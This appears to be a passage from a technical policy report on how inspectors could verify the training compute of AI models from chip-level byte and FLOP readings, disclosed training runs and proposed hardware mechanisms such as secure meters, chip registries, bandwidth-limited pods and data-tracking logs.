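Parameters, steps and m all cancel in the ratio of arithmetic to bytes, F/V, so it depends only on how many tokens a replica processes per step (b) and how many bytes a chip sends per parameter (κ). In the example, F/V is 2.46 × 10^21 operations divided by 8 × 10^17 bytes, or 3,072 operations per byte. With κ = 4, this gives the correct value, b = 2,048.

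The ratio is 3,072 in both runs, so it doesn't reveal N. Checking that the declared global batch divided by the declared number of replicas equals the measured b would not catch a developer who understated both figures in the same proportion. For example, a developer who used 16,384 chips could declare 2,048 chips and a global batch of 4.2 million tokens. This claim implies 2,048 tokens per chip, which would match the measurement exactly.

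Once the inspector has F, the byte count is no longer needed for the total. The run's compute is simply

$$C = N \times F$$

provided that all chips do the same amount of work. The number of chips is then the only missing factor. This formula also works for mixture-of-experts models, for which the ratio F/V is misleading. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with its small share of active parameters, the ratio would make b look about 18 times too small.

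Recomputation adds to the FLOP that a chip performs, which complicates FLOP readings. If it raised the operations per parameter and token from 6 to 8, the example's ratio would be 4,096, and an inspector who didn't know about it would infer 2,731 tokens per chip instead of 2,048. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example with a larger discrepancy, where chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the developer declares as 10^25. The developer could still be honest, because the Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave recomputation out of the total.

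Existing counters are also easy to attack. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates adapting them as the cheapest design it compares but the weakest against a developer who wants to cheat.

### More chips without more compute

In the comparison of 2,048 and 16,384 chips, each additional chip added text to every step. Developers can instead divide the same text among more chips. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, notes that planning often starts from a fixed batch size and a known number of chips. The next table shows the example run with eight times as many chips, used in different ways.

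| Use of the chips | Tokens per replica per step | Global batch | Steps | Bytes sent by one chip | FLOP of one chip | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 chips, for comparison | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 500,000 | 800 PB | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 16,384 chips, same text per chip, same steps | 2,048 | 33.6 million | 500,000 | 800 PB | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
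| 16,384 chips, same global batch | 256 | 4.2 million | 500,000 | 800 PB | 3.1 × 10^20 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 16,384 chips, larger batch, same total text | 2,048 | 33.6 million | 62,500 | 100 PB | 3.1 × 10^20 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 16,384 chips, eight per replica | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 500,000 | 100 PB | 3.1 × 10^20 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

With the same global batch and number of steps, C stays at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic it did before but still sends 800 petabytes.

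A chip count without a FLOP reading would therefore not be enough either. An inspector who knew that a run used 16,384 chips, and that one of them sent 800 petabytes, couldn't tell whether the total was 5.0 × 10^24 or 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector would also need the global batch, which can be calculated from the number of chips, the number of chips per replica and the tokens per replica.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) calculates how long a language model would take to train for one pass over 77 billion words if every data-parallel worker processed 128 samples per step. Going from 512 to 1,024 chips doubles the global batch from 65,536 to 131,072 samples and cuts the time from 11.1 days to 6.2. The same pass then takes half as many steps, so each chip sends about half as many bytes, but the total compute doesn't change.

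The runs in the last two rows of the table have the same bytes and FLOP per chip, so a running total can't distinguish them. Time-stamped readings can, because one run has 62,500 exchanges of 1.6 terabytes and the other has 500,000 exchanges of 200 gigabytes. These figures leave out activations, which would add a lot of traffic in the run with eight chips per replica.

Developers can't keep dividing a fixed batch among more chips without losing efficiency, because each chip's calculation time shrinks with its share of the batch while its communication time stays the same. According to How To Scale Your Model, the two times are equal on Google's TPU v5p at about 850 tokens per chip if the chip uses its links in all three directions of the network, and at 2,550 tokens if it uses only one.

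On this estimate, a batch of 4.2 million tokens could keep about 4,900 TPUs busy. With 16,384 TPUs, each would have 256 tokens per step and would spend most of its time waiting for the network. An inspector who already knows the batch size can use this limit to estimate the most chips the developer could sensibly have used, but can't use it to find an unknown batch size, because a developer with more chips can choose a larger batch.

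### Two minimums

One chip's readings can establish a minimum for total training compute. The simplest minimum is the number of operations the chip itself performed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defines the compute behind an output as the operations of the local chip plus those of all other chips whose data contributed to it. The other chips can only add to this, so the total C is at least the chip's own count F, after correcting for any recomputation. In the example, this minimum is 2.46 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the EU threshold.

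Memory requirements give a higher minimum. The byte count per step implies 400 billion parameters, which need 6.4 terabytes at 16 bytes each. With 80 gigabytes per chip, at least 80 chips must have taken part. If each did as much arithmetic as the one the inspector measured, the total is at least 80 × 2.46 × 10^21, or 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2% of the threshold. The true total would be about 26 times this minimum with 2,048 chips and about 205 times with 16,384.

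The inspector doesn't need to know m to calculate this minimum. If the 400 billion parameters are only one chip's piece, the whole model is larger and needs more memory. An error in κ matters more. A developer who used full sharding with κ = 6 would produce the same reading with 267 billion parameters, which fit on 54 chips.

The 16 bytes per parameter are also an assumption. How To Scale Your Model counts only 10, two for the parameter and eight for the optimizer's running averages, which lowers the minimum to 50 chips. A developer who moved the optimizer state to the servers' main memory would need only about 4 bytes per parameter on the chips, so 20 chips would be enough, but the PCIe counters would probably reveal that move.

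Activations add to the memory requirement. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that, with a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, its activations need about 60 gigabytes more, or 8 gigabytes more with recomputation. The inspector can't add a fixed allowance for activations, because the memory they need depends on how much text each chip processes at once.

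Even when a memory requirement is accurate, the minimum number of chips it implies can be far below the number in use. In the study by Hestness and colleagues, each worker needed 113.8 gigabytes of memory and each chip had 32, so a worker needed at least four chips. Their final plan used 2,048 chips because four would have taken years to process the data.

### Why there is no maximum

A model's memory needs set a minimum number of chips for training it, but no maximum. In plain data parallelism, each new chip has enough memory for its own copy of the model. With full sharding, each new chip reduces the share of the model that the others have to store. *How To Scale Your Model* concludes that both methods work with any number of chips, as long as the global batch keeps growing.

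A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the improvement no longer justifies the additional text. Kaplan and colleagues use the term "critical batch size" for the size that best balances training time against compute. An inspector might hope to use this size as a maximum for B, assuming that developers don't waste compute.

There are two problems with this. First, a developer in a hurry may accept the waste of an oversized batch, and the run would then use more compute, which is the case an inspector worries about. Second, the critical batch size depends on how good the model already is. In Kaplan and colleagues' fitted formula, it grows by about 65% when the loss falls by 10%, and an inspector can't infer the loss from a byte count.

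The only firm maximum is for the monitored chip. An H100 running for eight weeks can perform at most about 5 × 10^21 operations, twice the figure in the example. To get a maximum for the whole run, the inspector needs information from outside the chip that limits the number of chips, such as how many the developer owns.

Even an exact figure for one run's compute can be lower than the total that counts under the law. For the EU threshold, the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The chips that generate those samples run a finished model and exchange no gradients, so the byte count of a chip that trains the new model doesn't include their work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a related loophole,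 in which a developer presents successive parts of one large training run as unrelated runs.

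## Disclosed training runs: how widely the missing quantities vary

Readings from one chip can show how many parameters it exchanges and how much arithmetic it performs, but not the global batch or the number of chips. Reports on eight runs, most of them from 2025 and 2026, show no typical values that an inspector could use to fill in the missing quantities. Each chip's share of a step was about 1,000 tokens in one run and about 125,000 in another.

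### The same model on 8,192 and 16,384 chips

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model, comes closest to a controlled comparison. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it in two layouts that differed mainly in the number of H100 chips. In both, each replica of the model was spread across 128 chips, with the layers split into sixteen groups and eight chips working on each group. Each step covered about 16.8 million tokens in both layouts, so doubling the cluster doubled the number of replicas and halved the tokens each one processed per step.

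Each chip held 405/128 = 3.16 billion parameters. Meta sharded the optimizer state and the gradients but kept the parameters on the chips after the forward pass, so each step needed one all-gather of parameters and one reduce-scatter of gradients. Meta sent the gradients as 32-bit numbers. If it sent the parameters as 16-bit numbers, κ was 2 + 4 = 6 bytes per parameter. The next table applies the formulas for volume and compute to the reported layouts and chip speeds.

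| | 8,192 chips | 16,384 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicas | 64 | 128 |
| Tokens per replica per step | 262,144 | 131,072 |
| Global batch | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Gradient bytes of one chip | 12.7 GB | 12.7 GB |
| Gradients and parameters sent by one chip per step | 18.69 GB | 18.84 GB |
| FLOP of one chip per step | 5.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Reported FLOP per second of one chip | 4.3 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^14 |
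| Time per step | 11.6 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Training compute per step | 4.1 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^19 |

Doubling the number of chips raises the byte count by 0.8%. An inspector with time-stamped readings and a FLOP counter would notice shorter steps, with the chip doing half as much arithmetic in each. But Meta could also have caused both changes by keeping the same number of chips and halving the batch.

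Meta used a smaller batch earlier in the run. It started with 4 million tokens per step, doubled this after 252 million tokens, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion. On 8,192 chips, a batch of 8.4 million tokens gives each replica 131,072 tokens per step. One chip would then send 18.69 gigabytes and perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations, which matches the larger cluster's readings to within 1%, though the whole step would take half as much compute.

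The chip's total traffic would change much more, falling by almost half when the cluster doubles, because each replica would process half as much text. With the standard scheme of four all-reduces per layer, each of the eight chips that share a layer would send about 470 gigabytes of activations per step in the smaller cluster and 240 gigabytes in the larger one.

For long documents, Meta used a third layout on 16,384 chips, in which sixteen chips divided each sequence of 131,072 tokens. Each replica then used 2,048 chips. Dividing the text doesn't divide the parameters, so each chip still held 3.16 billion of them. Multiplying that figure by 2,048 would give an estimate of 6.5 trillion parameters, sixteen times the model's actual size.

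DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has since replaced the ring for part of its gradient exchange. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a run in which each chip sends pieces of its expert gradients directly to the chips responsible for them, which add them up in 32-bit numbers. The chips send the pieces as 16-bit numbers, which halves the volume. Each chip still sends every piece except its own, or (n − 1)/n of its gradient, as in a ring's reduce-scatter. The new method therefore changes κ but doesn't make n easier to find.

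### Eight runs side by side

Three of the eight models in the next table are dense: Llama 3 405B, Apertus 70B and LLM-jp-4 8B. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus 70B and described it in *Apertus* (2025). *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-jp-4 8B, a small Japanese model trained on a very large amount of text.

The other five are mixture-of-experts models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for its two successors, Pro and Flash, come from *DeepSeek-V4*. The figures for Solar Open, a South Korean model, are planned values from the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The smallest model is a baseline from an experiment in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026).

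| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Largest global batch | Most chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 16.8 million | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | – | 4,096 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 1,360 | 8.4 million | – | 6.0 × 10^23 |
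| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 62.9 million | 2,048 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 673 | 94.4 million | – | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 75.5 million | – | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open | 100 billion (10 billion) | 20 trillion | 2,000 | – | 480 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Baseline model | 10 billion (1 billion) | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 | 8 million | 64 | 6.3 × 10^21 |

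The compute figures for Llama and Apertus come from their developers. The others are estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this estimate is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is too close to tell whether the run exceeded it.

The number of chips is a poor guide to batch size. DeepSeek-V3 used an eighth as many chips as Llama but processed almost four times as much text in each step. The batch size per chip was 1,024 tokens for Llama on its larger cluster, 30,720 for DeepSeek-V3 and 125,000 for the baseline model. Without a reading of the chip's arithmetic, an inspector with a verified chip count could still be wrong about the batch size by a factor of a hundred.

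The batch size also changes within a run. DeepSeek raised V3's from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens and then held it there. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, the batch grew from 12.6 million to 62.9 million tokens. Two later stages used longer sequences but fewer per step, so a step still covered 62.9 million tokens. The gradient stayed the same size throughout. The whole run took roughly 240,000 steps. Someone who knew only the initial batch size and assumed it never changed would calculate about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of the true number.

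The number of chips can change too. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apertus team temporarily added chips to meet a deadline. In every phase, the team also adjusted the number of replicas and the split of each replica to suit the available machines. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Using 4,096 chips for 90 days, which *Apertus* gives as a realistic duration, would take 8.8 million chip-hours, almost 50% more.

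Chip-hours don't determine the amount of arithmetic either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists six stages of training for the next 70-billion-parameter model, all on 512 servers with four chips each. The speed ranged from 713 tokens per second per chip in the first stage to 219 in the last, which used the longest sequences. The chips achieved between 20% and 33% of their nominal peak speed. An inspector who assumed the 50% utilisation in the European Commission's example would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

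### Guessing the amount of text from the size of the model

An inspector who knows the number of parameters might try to estimate the number of tokens from what is known about efficient training. The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 model from Google DeepMind, is the best-known guide. For a fixed amount of training compute, it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. For a dense model with P parameters, the compute would then be

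$$C \approx 6 \times P \times 20P = 120P^2$$

The next table compares this estimate with the disclosed compute. In the middle column, the inspector knows only the total number of parameters, which is the most a byte count could supply, and treats the model as dense. In the last column, the inspector also knows the number of active parameters and estimates compute as 6 × active parameters × 20 × total parameters. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses this formula for mixture-of-experts models.

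| Model | Estimate if treated as dense | Estimate with active parameters known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.9 times too low | 1.9 times too low |
| Apertus 70B | 11 times too low | 11 times too low |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 68 times too low | 68 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 times too high | 10% too low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 times too high | 3% too low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.9 times too high | 5.6 times too low |
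| Solar Open | correct | 10 times too low |
| Baseline model | 1.9 times too high | 5.3 times too low |

The dense estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above even the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, but the run actually used close to 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is right for Solar Open only because two errors cancel. The model has a tenth of the active parameters that the estimate assumes, but it was trained on ten times as much text as the estimate assumes.

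Knowing the active parameters helps a great deal with DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, which had 22 and 21 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters rather than only the active ones. The similar ratios look like a coincidence, since V4-Flash, from the same developer and the same report, had 113.

The rule fails because it gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for a fixed training budget is also uncertain. From its own experiments, Meta calculated that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

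An inspector can't safely use the rule as a minimum, even though every estimate in the last column is too low. The rule would overestimate the compute of GPT-3, an older model, by a factor of twelve, because OpenAI trained it on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

### Whether efficient training limits the batch

Time-stamped readings from one chip can give both the number of parameters and the number of steps, S. For a dense model, that leaves only the global batch size unknown. Developers have a reason not to make it much larger than the critical batch size. With small batches, doubling the batch halves the steps needed to reach a given loss, so the total text used stays the same. Beyond the critical size, the number of steps falls much more slowly, so the extra text is increasingly wasted.

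*Power Lines* (2025) defines this size so that it can be measured. Let D_min be the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss, which requires small batches. With a batch of B tokens, the run needs

$$D = D_{\min} \times \left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

At the critical batch size, a run therefore needs twice the minimum amount of text, and at three times that size it needs four times the minimum. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) uses the same term for a smaller size, the largest batch that requires no extra text. A developer may therefore be below the critical size in the first sense but above it in the second.

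The critical size depends mostly on how much text the run uses. *Power Lines* quotes a fit from an earlier study, based on experiments with a 302-million-parameter model, that gives a critical size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. In that study, the critical size changed little with model size when the amount of text stayed the same.

An inspector doesn't know D, but D is the batch times the number of steps. Assuming that the developer trained exactly at the critical size, the inspector can substitute B × S for D and solve for the batch:

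$$B = 22.91 \times (B \times S)^{0.47} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B \approx 368 \times S^{0.887}$$

For four of the disclosed runs, this gives the following estimates. The step counts come from the reported tokens and batch schedules.

| Model | Steps | Estimated batch | Average batch used | Resulting error in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.1 million | 84 million | 14 million | 6 times too high |
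| Baseline model | 131,000 | 13 million | 8 million | 1.6 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 240,000 | 22 million | 62 million | 2.8 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 350,000 | 30 million | 94 million | 3 times too low |

The method even ranks the four runs incorrectly, giving Llama the largest batch when two of the others had larger ones. It amplifies small departures from the rule, because a smaller batch also means more steps, and more steps make the estimate larger. The estimates of training compute have the same errors as the estimates of token count. If the method gave 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a new run, errors like these would mean the actual figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25, or half to nine times the EU threshold. Four runs are a small sample, so the true range could be wider.

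*Power Lines* also quotes a different fit, which predicts the best batch size from compute as 0.292 × C^0.3271 and is no more accurate. It gives 68 million tokens for Llama, where the developer used about 17 million, and 31 million for DeepSeek-V3, where the developer used about 63 million.

More recent experiments suggest that the critical size can change. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes training one model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000, 512,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens. The researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of each parameter change) at every batch size. The lowest loss varied by no more than 0.001 up to a million tokens and 0.004 at two million, so they concluded that all four batches were below the critical size. The earlier fit puts the critical size at about 1.2 million tokens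 for this amount of text. On that estimate, a batch of two million tokens should need more than twice as much text as one of 256,000 to reach the same loss.

The optimizer also affects how much text a large batch wastes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, needed less text than a version of Adam, and that this advantage held or grew as batches became larger, even beyond the critical size. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4's parameters, which may be one reason its batches could be so large. A batch-size limit measured with one optimizer may therefore be too low for a newer one.

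Efficiency doesn't set much of a lower limit on batch size either. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula in which very small batches also raise the loss, so each amount of text has a best batch size. But in the experiment with four batch sizes, an eightfold range made almost no difference to the loss. A developer can choose a batch size within such a range to suit the number of chips available.

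### How large a cluster can usefully be

If the batch has no firm limit, physics might still limit the cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled when chips that share a step start to spend more time moving data than calculating. They treat a server with eight H100 chips as one unit and find the smallest piece of work that keeps it busy: a square piece of a layer's parameters with a side of w = 26,400, applied to q = 591 tokens at a time. For a dense model with L layers, the largest number of servers that can work efficiently is then

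$$\text{servers} \approx \frac{B \times P}{4 \times L \times w^2 \times q}$$

For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, the formula gives about 33,000 servers, or 260,000 chips, at a batch size of 16.8 million tokens. That is sixteen times as many chips as Meta used. The formula also depends on the unknown batch size. A developer who doubles the batch size can use twice as many chips, so the formula can't limit both the batch size and the number of chips.

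To find the largest efficient training run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and the Chinchilla rule. They get a model with about 12 trillion parameters, trained on roughly 2.4 million H100 chips using 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Their more detailed simulation gives the same total compute. Above that total, chips drop below 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain.

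A larger run is still possible at lower efficiency, up to a limit set by delays. Every matrix multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, including communication, and the layers have to run in order. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work. A three-month run could therefore fit about 2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, it could process almost 10^16 tokens, enough under the Chinchilla rule to train a model with 4 × 10^14 parameters. That training would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

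Both limits are far above the legal thresholds. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.9 × 10^21 operations in three months, so 2,600 chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in that time and 26,000 can reach 10^26. The efficiency limit of 2.4 million chips is about 900 times the first number and 90 times the second. The gap is so large because delays of microseconds hardly matter in current runs, where a single matrix multiplication typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. An inspector who knows only that a run stayed below the physical limit therefore can't tell whether it crossed a threshold.

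These limits are rough, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty at one or two orders of magnitude. In the simplified formulas, the largest run depends on the square of the batch size. They assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, or about threefold for every thousandfold increase. Researchers at DeepSeek found roughly a cube root, or tenfold growth for the same increase. Using the cube root raises the efficiency limit in the simulation from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cost would limit runs well before that, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

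### What developers leave out

These eight runs are not a representative sample, because their developers chose to describe them. Openness is one of the aims of Apertus and LLM-jp-4, whereas Liu and colleagues write that the developers of many leading models don't disclose the full process. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to speculate about recent methods because the leading AI companies had become more secretive. The comparison therefore leaves out the closed models most likely to exceed a threshold, and their batches and cluster sizes could lie well outside the ranges in the tables.

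Reports on open models can also lack details that an inspector needs to interpret a byte count. Avesani and colleagues found that technical reports tend to cover architecture, data and benchmark results but often omit how developers split the model, where they placed the chips and how the network connected them. The Llama paper, however, gives three complete layouts of the same model.

Outsiders also can't check a reported chip count by repeating the training. Liu and colleagues publish their data, software and procedure so that others can reproduce LLM-jp-4. But a batch produces the same update, apart from rounding, whether it is split across a hundred chips or a thousand, so a successful reproduction wouldn't show how many chips the original run used.

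## Proposed designs: what chip counts, run membership and shared logs add

If every chip in a training run had a reliable FLOP counter, an inspector could add up the readings to get the run's total compute, C, without any byte counts. But the inspector would have to know which readings to add, because a developer's chips may be training one model or several.

### One run or eight

A developer with 16,384 chips could use them all to train one model, as in the earlier example with 400 billion parameters. The developer could instead split them into eight clusters of 2,048 chips and train eight models of the same size for the same number of steps.

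| | One run on 16,384 chips | Eight runs on 2,048 chips each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP of each chip | 2.46 × 10^21 | 2.46 × 10^21 |
| FLOP of all chips | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Bytes sent by all chips | 13,106 EB | 13,101 EB |
| Training compute of the largest run | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Runs above the EU threshold | 1 | 0 |

The number of chips and the total FLOP are the same in both cases, and the total bytes differ by less than 0.05%. Only the single large run exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector needs to know which chips trained together (the run membership).

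The total compute of all a developer's chips sets a maximum for any single run, which one chip's readings can't do. In the example, no run can have used more than 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, unless it started from a model trained earlier. If the total were below 10^25 FLOP, it wouldn't matter which chips belonged to which run. But 16,384 chips working at the example's pace pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so run membership usually matters for large developers.

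Membership also changes during a run. The Apertus team added chips for part of its run, and operators of large clusters regularly replace broken ones. An inspector therefore needs to know when each chip joined and left, and its meter readings at those times.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same gap between what it limits and what an agency can monitor. It sets thresholds in FLOP per training run but defines the clusters it covers by capacity, starting just above that of 16 H100 chips. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations. An agency that monitored every covered cluster would still have to find out which ones had trained a model together.

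### Secure meters

Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users could reset only in permitted circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. These meters would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and the data that leaves the chip, so they could supply both F (the chip's own FLOP) and V (its bytes sent).

The count also has to survive a power loss. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't save every change to a number that rises by hundreds of trillions per second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at regular intervals, such as hourly. A capacitor would store enough energy for one last save if the power failed.

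The chip would sign each reading with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that this chip produced the reading and that nobody had changed it since.

The signature doesn't prove that the meter counted correctly, so an inspector has to trust the meter as well as the key. Similar components already exist in other products, but their designers had weaker attackers in mind, and researchers have not yet tested them extensively on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review by Ansari, argues that imperfect protection may be enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections.

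Secure meters on every chip would give the inspector each chip's count, but would not show which chips worked on the same training run. O'Gara and colleagues note that a trusted report from one chip may contain too little information about what many chips did together, and they call for research on chips that report as a network.

### Declared chip-hours and workload registries

The simplest source for the number of chips is the company that rents them out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute as

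$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

For 16,384 H100s running for 58 days at half their peak speed, this gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would add up the compute from all of a customer's jobs, compare the result with the chip-hours on the customer's bills, and report the total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

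The bills are useful evidence because the provider has commercial reasons to count chips correctly. But a customer's total is the same for one large run as for eight smaller ones. The provider's records of individual jobs could distinguish them, so an auditor would need those records too. According to Ansari, providers already collect this kind of information, but each provider's records cover only its own chips, not those a developer owns.

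*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes compute accounting, a method for whole data centres. The operator keeps a registry of what the chips did. Inspectors count the chips and verify as many of the entries as they can. The aim is to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a prohibited run.

A cluster of 16,384 H100s provides about 22 million chip-hours over eight weeks. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours at peak speed. To rule out an undeclared run above the threshold, inspectors would therefore have to verify at least 87% of the chip time. The requirement would be stricter in practice, because confirming that a declared run took place doesn't account for every operation its chips could have performed.

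Inspectors could verify a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would hand over the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspectors would start from one saved copy, repeat the steps that followed and compare the result with the next copy. Repeating one in every thousand steps of the larger example run would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a day on 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed.

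This check lets inspectors calculate C without learning how many chips shared each batch. Repeating some training steps confirms the number of parameters and the global batch B for those steps, and the sequence of saved copies supports the declared number of steps. C is then 6 × parameters × B × steps. The check covers only runs in the registry, so the chip-hours must also add up.

The main objection is confidentiality, because a registry detailed enough to let someone repeat a run contains the model, the training data and the developer's methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the registry encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust not to leak its contents, and they call such a facility "a tall order".

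Compute accounting also depends on a complete list of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on compute use. Public information is incomplete. The paper cites figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the facilities of only 15%. An inspector with a full registry would know the maximum number of chips a developer could have used, but not how many it used in any one run.

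### Pods with limited outside bandwidth

Inspectors could avoid having to work out which chips belong to a run if the network kept every run within a small group of chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe one design in which the chips in such a group, called a pod, exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside it.

Scher and Thiergart work out an example with pods of 128 H100s, the number of chips that held one replica of Llama 3 405B in most of Meta's run. That model's gradient takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and a training step took 6.2 seconds on the larger cluster. A pod that trained at this pace with other pods would have to send about 131 gigabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, at which sending a single gradient would take 75 days.

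A pod that runs a finished model could still work under this limit, because only tokens have to enter and leave, which they estimate takes at most 85 kilobytes per second. They assume that compressing gradients and exchanging them less often could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, but even then, training across pods would take about a hundred times as long as usual.

One bandwidth limit works for clusters of any size because, in a ring, a pod has to send between one and two gradients' worth of data per exchange, whether it joins one other pod or a thousand. For the same reason, byte counts are poor evidence of cluster size.

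The inspector learns the maximum size of a run. At peak speed, one pod of 128 H100s would take two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations. The limit suits an agreement that bans large runs, because it prevents them, but it can't help measure a large run that the law allows.

Inspectors would have to trust the network equipment and make sure that the pod had no other connections. They could do this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. Under the limit, a developer would need 75 days to load the Llama model into a pod, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that occasionally permits fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. Generating images or video might exceed the limit at any time.

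O'Gara and colleagues describe a second design, which gives each chip a cryptographic identity that other chips check before exchanging data with it. A regulator could then limit how many chips may connect. The identity checks could also produce a record of which chips took part in a run, but a list of each chip's direct partners would not show the whole group. In a ring of 16,384 chips, for example, each chip exchanges data with only two neighbours, so an inspector would have to link the lists from chip to chip to find every member.

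### A log that travels with the data

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, describes a design that joins these lists automatically. Each AI chip would have a small trusted processor inside an enclosure that detects tampering. In the version for counting FLOP, this device, called the Interlock, sits between the chip and the network, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. A modified network card could do the job. The count would work as follows:

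1. The operator switches the chip off and on again, which clears any data left over from earlier work.
2. The Interlock creates a new session ID for the chip and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. While the chip works, the Interlock keeps the count up to date, for example by reading the chip's performance counters.
4. Before the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock sends its whole log, which lists every source that could have influenced the data and the FLOP count of each.
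5. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For sources already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

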